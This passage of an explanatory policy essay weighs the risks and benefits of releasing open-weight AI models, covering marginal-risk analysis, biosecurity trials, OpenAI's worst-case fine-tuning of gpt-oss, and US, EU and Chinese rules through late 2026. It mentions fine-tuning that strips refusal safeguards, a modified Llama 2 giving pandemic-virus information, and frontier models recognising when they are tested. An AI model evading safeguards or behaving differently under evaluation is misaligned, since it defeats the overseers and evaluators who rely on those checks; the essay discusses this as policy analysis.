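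The fourth step is to look for evidence that open-weight models add to those risks, given those defences. The figures below are invented. They assume that 10% of the emails get past the filters and that 5% of the people who receive one pay. The last column assumes that better filters let through only 5% of the emails.

| How the gang writes its emails | Emails sent | Victims with current filters | Victims with better filters |
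|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 400 | 2 | 1 |
| With a closed chatbot | 3,000 | 15 | 7.5 |
| With an open-weight model | 4,000 | 20 | 10 |

With current filters, the open-weight model adds 18 victims compared with writing by hand, but only 5 compared with the closed chatbot. Better filters would reduce the difference between the two models to 2.5. People who want to restrict open-weight models and people who want to release them could each cite a correct figure from this table.

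The fifth step is to estimate how easily defences could improve, which accounts for the difference between the last two columns. The sixth is to state the assumptions. An important one here is that the closed chatbot's owner blocks only a quarter of the gang's emails. If the owner blocked nearly all of them, the release would add far more victims. Kapoor and colleagues warn against taking such protection for granted, since people can get around closed services' safeguards too.

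Kapoor and colleagues thought existing measures already address phishing well, because filters can catch a suspicious email whether a person or a model wrote it. This argument is convincing for filters that check the sender or a link, but less so for filters that look for the same text in many messages, because a model can word every email differently. The most important number is how many more successful frauds gangs commit with an open-weight model than with the alternatives. Hazell gave no evidence on this and did not consider existing defences in a 2023 study of phishing with language models, one of seven misuse studies that Kapoor and colleagues reviewed.

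Six of the seven studies left out at least part of the analysis. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the studies could not show by themselves that open models had increased the risk, but not that the studies were wrong. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states that most evaluations still lack baselines.

Kapoor and colleagues did judge the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but open image models let users with no special skill produce them, and anyone could tune a model to depict a particular person. There were already documented victims. Many of the models ran on a phone or laptop, so restricting general-purpose models was no longer practical. Kapoor and colleagues instead recommended acting against versions built to make such images and against distribution of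 the images.

They judged the risk low for software that automatically finds security flaws. Attackers already had such tools, defenders could use them too, and no criminals were known to have succeeded with an open model. But they assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. In April 2026, Anthropic strictly limited the release of Mythos, a closed model, after warning that it was adept at finding such flaws (The Straits Times, *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*). Open-weight models are only four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, so the 2024 judgement can't be applied to the models of late 2026 without new evidence.

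Even a complete analysis of this kind does not settle whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues point out that it leaves out the benefits of release and any risks nobody has thought of.

### The case against releasing highly capable models

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, made one of the most detailed cases for holding some weights back. They were concerned about future models that could help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. They accepted that open-source release had brought substantial net benefits for most software and AI so far, and that the models of 2023 were arguably not capable enough to pose the most extreme risks.

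They argued that open-source software is a misleading precedent. When a program's code is public, outsiders can find its flaws and the maintainers can distribute a fix. Flaws in a language model take longer to investigate and are harder to fix. Even if the developer produces a safer version, nobody has to switch to it, and people who want to exploit the flaw have a reason not to.

Seger and colleagues argued that tests of the original model reveal too little about what people will do with it, because users can remove its safeguards and train it to do things it could not do before. They wanted developers to assess how dangerous a model could become after fine-tuning. Later research on tampering has strengthened this point, since no method of training models to refuse has yet withstood a determined attempt to undo it.

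The most important argument is that a developer who withholds a model can still release it later, but can't take it back once it is released. Suppose releasing a model now would bring 10 units of benefit, with a 1% chance of enabling a disaster that does 2,000 units of harm. The expected value is 10 − 0.01 × 2,000, or −10. If waiting a year would reduce the benefit to 8 units but reveal whether the model was dangerous, the developer could release it only if it was safe, for an expected value of 0.99 × 8, or about 7.9.

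Waiting is clearly better with these invented numbers, but not with all plausible ones. If the harm from the disaster were 200 instead of 2,000, immediate release would come out at 8, about the same as waiting. Waiting is also worth less if a year of testing would reveal little. If another company releases an equally capable model in the meantime, the first company prevents almost no harm by waiting. So people who agree that releases are irreversible can still disagree about whether a particular model should be released.

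Developers can restrict access to a closed model after releasing it. On 12 June 2026, the US Department of Commerce directed Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). Anthropic could comply because it ran the model itself. If the weights had been public, the order would not have affected copies people had already downloaded.

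Seger and colleagues proposed other ways to get some of the benefits of openness. A developer could release a model in stages or give researchers and auditors deeper access than ordinary customers have. The public could also have a say in how companies develop and govern AI. Because developers might not adopt such measures voluntarily, Seger and colleagues wanted governments to enforce them when the stakes were high enough, for example through licensing and liability law. They also expected that some models would become safe to release later, as society became better prepared.

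### The case for release

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, from October 2023, agreed that people could abuse open models, but said that the same was true of proprietary technology and that public access and scrutiny had repeatedly made technology safer. The statement called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight proprietary control could protect society from large-scale harm.

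Part of this case is that if only a few companies hold the most capable models, those companies decide for everyone what the models will and won't do, and a mistake in one model can affect many of the products built on it. Kapoor and colleagues argue that open models let more people decide what counts as acceptable behaviour. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* adds that a variety of open models would make it harder for a government to interfere with access to information.

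Privacy is a more everyday benefit. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send patients' records to another company, and a bank can tune a model on confidential documents without showing them to the developer. Companies that offer closed models can promise not to keep such data, but their customers usually can't check whether they do.

Open weights also make it cheaper to enter the market. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the Llama 2 models took 3.3 million processor-hours, which would have cost about $6 million at cloud prices in early 2024. A small company could start from the finished weights instead. But someone still has to pay for the original training, and open models do little to reduce the power of the few companies that make the chips. Developers of open models also tend to learn less from their users, because they can't see users' conversations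 with the models.

Researchers need weights for many kinds of safety work. They can't use an ordinary chat service to examine a model's internal calculations or test how well a safeguard survives changes to the weights. The service's filters may block the behaviour they want to study, and its owner may retire the model before anyone can repeat an experiment. Taori and colleagues said they built Alpaca partly because academics had no easily accessible model that came close to OpenAI's. Some research, such as tracing a bias back to its source, requires the training data as well as the weights.

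Giving selected researchers access to closed models, as Seger and colleagues proposed, would meet some of these needs with less risk, though not those of the hospital or the bank. The company being studied would also help decide who could study it and how. Independent bodies could choose the researchers instead, but they might still leave out small groups and people in other countries.

Defenders of computer systems have a similar interest in models they control. In July 2026 Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose partners include Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face. The partners argue that security teams need models they can inspect, adapt and run themselves. Shivam notes that Nvidia stands to gain, since wider use of open models increases demand for its chips. Even so, the student defenders had this problem when closed models refused their requests.

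The two sides disagree less than they appear to in public. Most of the benefits that advocates of openness list come from existing models, while Seger and colleagues worried about a small number of more capable ones. The hard cases are new models that are useful for research and business but might also give dangerous help to a few people.

### Evidence from biology

Biological weapons are the usual example of such help, because one successful attack could kill a very large number of people. In 2023 Gopal and colleagues ran an exercise in which participants used Llama 2 and a version modified to stop refusing to look for information about obtaining a pandemic virus. The modified model gave some participants accurate information that the original withheld.

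The exercise had no comparison group that used only the internet, so it could not show how much the model had added. If participants could have found the same facts with a search engine in the same time, the marginal risk would have been zero. Critics pointed out that the information was publicly available. Kapoor and colleagues also cite two 2024 studies that made this comparison and found that language models did not significantly increase access to the information needed for an attack.

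Besides finding information, someone who wants to produce a virus has to obtain materials and carry out difficult laboratory procedures, and written instructions leave out much of what an experienced scientist knows. If those are the main obstacles, a model that answers factual questions may make little difference, but one that helps a beginner work out why an experiment failed might make more.

In a randomized trial published in February 2026, researchers assigned 153 people with little relevant experience to work on a set of laboratory tasks either with language models or with the internet alone. Of those with the models, 5.2% completed the set, compared with 6.6% of those without them.

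If the groups were about equal in size, those percentages amount to four people in one group and five in the other. The margin of error on the difference is between 7 and 8 percentage points either way, so the models could have nearly doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help. It also doesn't show how much they would help someone who already had some training.

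It also can't show what later models would do. The closed models of mid-2025 were ahead of any model people could download then, but Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag implies that open-weight models reached the same general level by about the end of that year. Models released since then may be better at guiding laboratory work, and users may have become better at getting help from them, so a new trial would have to test both possibilities.

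### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a well-funded attacker might. They then compared the result with other models, but did not test whether the models could help a novice.

The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" risk level in both biology and cybersecurity. The altered model was at most slightly better than existing open-weight models in biology, and no better than the best of them in cybersecurity. OpenAI said these findings contributed to its decision to release the weights.

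This was much closer to what Seger and colleagues had recommended than an ordinary pre-release test, which measures the model's behaviour only with its safeguards in place. It also compared the model with o3 to assess how dangerous it could be in absolute terms, and with other open-weight models to assess how much risk its release would add.

The main weakness is that OpenAI tested its own product and set the threshold it had to stay under. Its researchers had more computing power and expertise than most attackers, which makes the test fairly demanding. But they could try only the training methods and software available in 2025. Someone with the same weights a year later can use better ones, and OpenAI cannot withdraw the model if a new method works.

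*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* uses DeepSeek-R1 as an example to argue that, for releases in general, improved reasoning can make misuse more practical if people can still get around a model's safeguards, and later fine-tuning can weaken those safeguards further. Frontier models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested, so reassuring results before release may be less reliable. The paper therefore recommends setting conditions in advance that would trigger a new evaluation. For an open-weight model, the new evaluation could warn defenders and inform the next release, but it could not undo the earlier release.

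### US policy from 2023 to 2025

In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley sent Meta a letter asking it to explain LLaMA's release, but the letter imposed no obligation. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 180 times as many as were used to train LLaMA-65B. The order also told the Department of Commerce to prepare a report on the benefits and risks of releasing weights, but it did not prohibit anyone from releasing them.

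Companies and campaigners tried to influence that report. In March 2024, Mozilla published a joint letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, urging the White House and Congress to "exercise great caution" about regulating the publication of open models (Mozilla, 2024).

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Department of Commerce, published the report in July 2024. The agency judged the evidence too weak to justify restricting open weights at that time, and recommended that the government collect evidence, monitor new models for signs of danger, and keep open the possibility of restrictions. This was essentially a marginal-risk argument, and its conclusion depended on continued monitoring.

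President Donald Trump repealed Biden's order in January 2025. His administration's AI action plan, published that July, encouraged open-weight models because they help start-ups, researchers and organisations with sensitive data, and could spread American technology and values abroad. The plan left the decision to release a model to its developer. The government had gone from studying whether to restrict open models to promoting them, although no new evidence had settled how dangerous they were.

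### The European Union's exemptions

The EU's AI Act sets rules for developers of general-purpose models, including language models, but exempts open-source developers from some of them. A developer who publishes a model's weights under a free and open-source licence does not have to supply the technical documentation that the Act otherwise requires. The developer must still publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law.

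To qualify, the licence must let people use, modify and distribute the model freely. Apache 2.0 does, but Meta's Llama 2 licence would be hard to fit into this definition because it restricts use.

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents, even if the weights are free to download. This follows Seger and colleagues' distinction between ordinary and highly capable models, but training computation is only a rough measure of danger. A small model trained on a stronger model's answers may be more capable than a larger one that took far more computation.

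These rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. It can now fine a company that releases a covered model without the required assessment, although it can't retrieve the released weights.

### Why the US testing programme leaves out open models

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary programme for testing advanced models. Companies can give the government access to them for up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials briefing companies on 4 August said the programme would cover only closed models.

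Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define the last two conditions. Under the framework's terms, nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting open models after their release. The White House did not plan to publish the document, so these details come from people who had seen it or attended the briefings.

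The exemption is odd because testing before release matters most for a model that nobody can withdraw, yet the programme covers only models whose owners can change or withdraw them at any time. There is a practical reason to leave out Chinese developers, who have little incentive to cooperate with a voluntary American programme. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said that companies took part to stay in the US government's good graces and that "China doesn't care about that." But this does not explain why the programme leaves out American open-weight models, whose developers might well agree to testing.

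Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models. The Straits Times reported that some officials had also considered restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued that open models improve security. Both have commercial interests in the outcome, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that run open ones.

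Limits on the use of Chinese models are a separate matter. Axios reported in August that the government was still negotiating over access and procurement. In September the Open-Source AI Leadership Act advanced in Congress. The bill would promote American open models and require regular public warnings about the risks of models from foreign adversaries, according to *GT Voice*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that opposes the bill. The warnings might influence companies and public agencies but would not prevent anyone from downloading a model.

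The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving American laboratories the protection from antitrust law that they want for cooperating on security. In return, they would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The plan's success would depend on what counted as passing. The institute acknowledges that few models may be both strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to release.

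Congress could still take a different course. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November 2026, and Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a broader AI bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 1 December 2026). The new version would expand reporting of safety incidents and override only state laws that are less strict. Incident reports would be easier to collect from closed services, whose owners can see how people use them, than from people running modified models at home.

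### China's proposed controls on exporting weights

By 2026 many of the leading open-weight models came from China, so Chinese policy mattered as much as American policy to people who used them. In July President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but also for security and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warned against reading Xi's support for open source as a decision to accept whatever risks open models might bring.

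On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exporting a model's weights would require a licence if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the global top ten on measures such as performance, usage, safety or training efficiency. The draft does not specify whose rankings count.

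No released Chinese model was thought to have reached the first threshold by 20 October. Since mid-2024 only four had reached the second, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The third could cover many more, since organisations rank models differently and a high rank on one measure might be enough.

| Rule | Threshold | What it requires above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023, repealed in 2025 | 10²⁶ operations | Reports to the government |
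| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Risk assessment and other duties, even for open-source models |
| China's draft of October 2026 | 10²⁶ operations, 2 trillion parameters or a global top-ten ranking | A licence to export the weights |

The largest Chinese models took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, according to Epoch AI figures that ChinaTalk cites. This puts them above the EU's compute threshold but well below China's.

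The Ministry of Commerce said it wanted to prevent misuse, including attacks on critical infrastructure. ChinaTalk sees the controls on frontier models as mainly a way to protect intellectual property, because they also cover unpublished source code and training techniques. Preventing misuse might require restrictions on weights that a company chooses to publish, but protecting trade secrets doesn't.

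The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reported that China's draft export rule would not cover open-source technology already in the public domain, and that the government promised simplified procedures, such as automatic licences, for exports of open-source AI. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft would also exclude access through programming interfaces. The rule will add little more than paperwork if officials approve every open release automatically, but if they can refuse or delay a licence, they will have a control over releases that neither the US nor the EU has claimed.

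According to Shivam, Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told the South China Morning Post that it was unclear how the quick approvals would work in practice. Colville also thought the rules could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and foreign cloud companies. ChinaTalk suggested that the rules might also speed up some releases, since companies had a reason to publish their largest models before the rules became final.

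Public consultation on the draft ran until 15 November. In the meantime, exporters have had to register the listed technologies with the government before sending them abroad. The registration form asks about exports made without a contract, which may include publishing weights online, according to ChinaTalk.

The licence requirement would affect people who run models at home mainly through future releases. They can keep using weights they have already downloaded, and the models that fit on their machines are far below the size threshold of 2 trillion parameters. Qwen3.6 27B, for example, has 27 billion. A small model could still need a licence if it ranked among the ten most used or most efficiently trained in the world.
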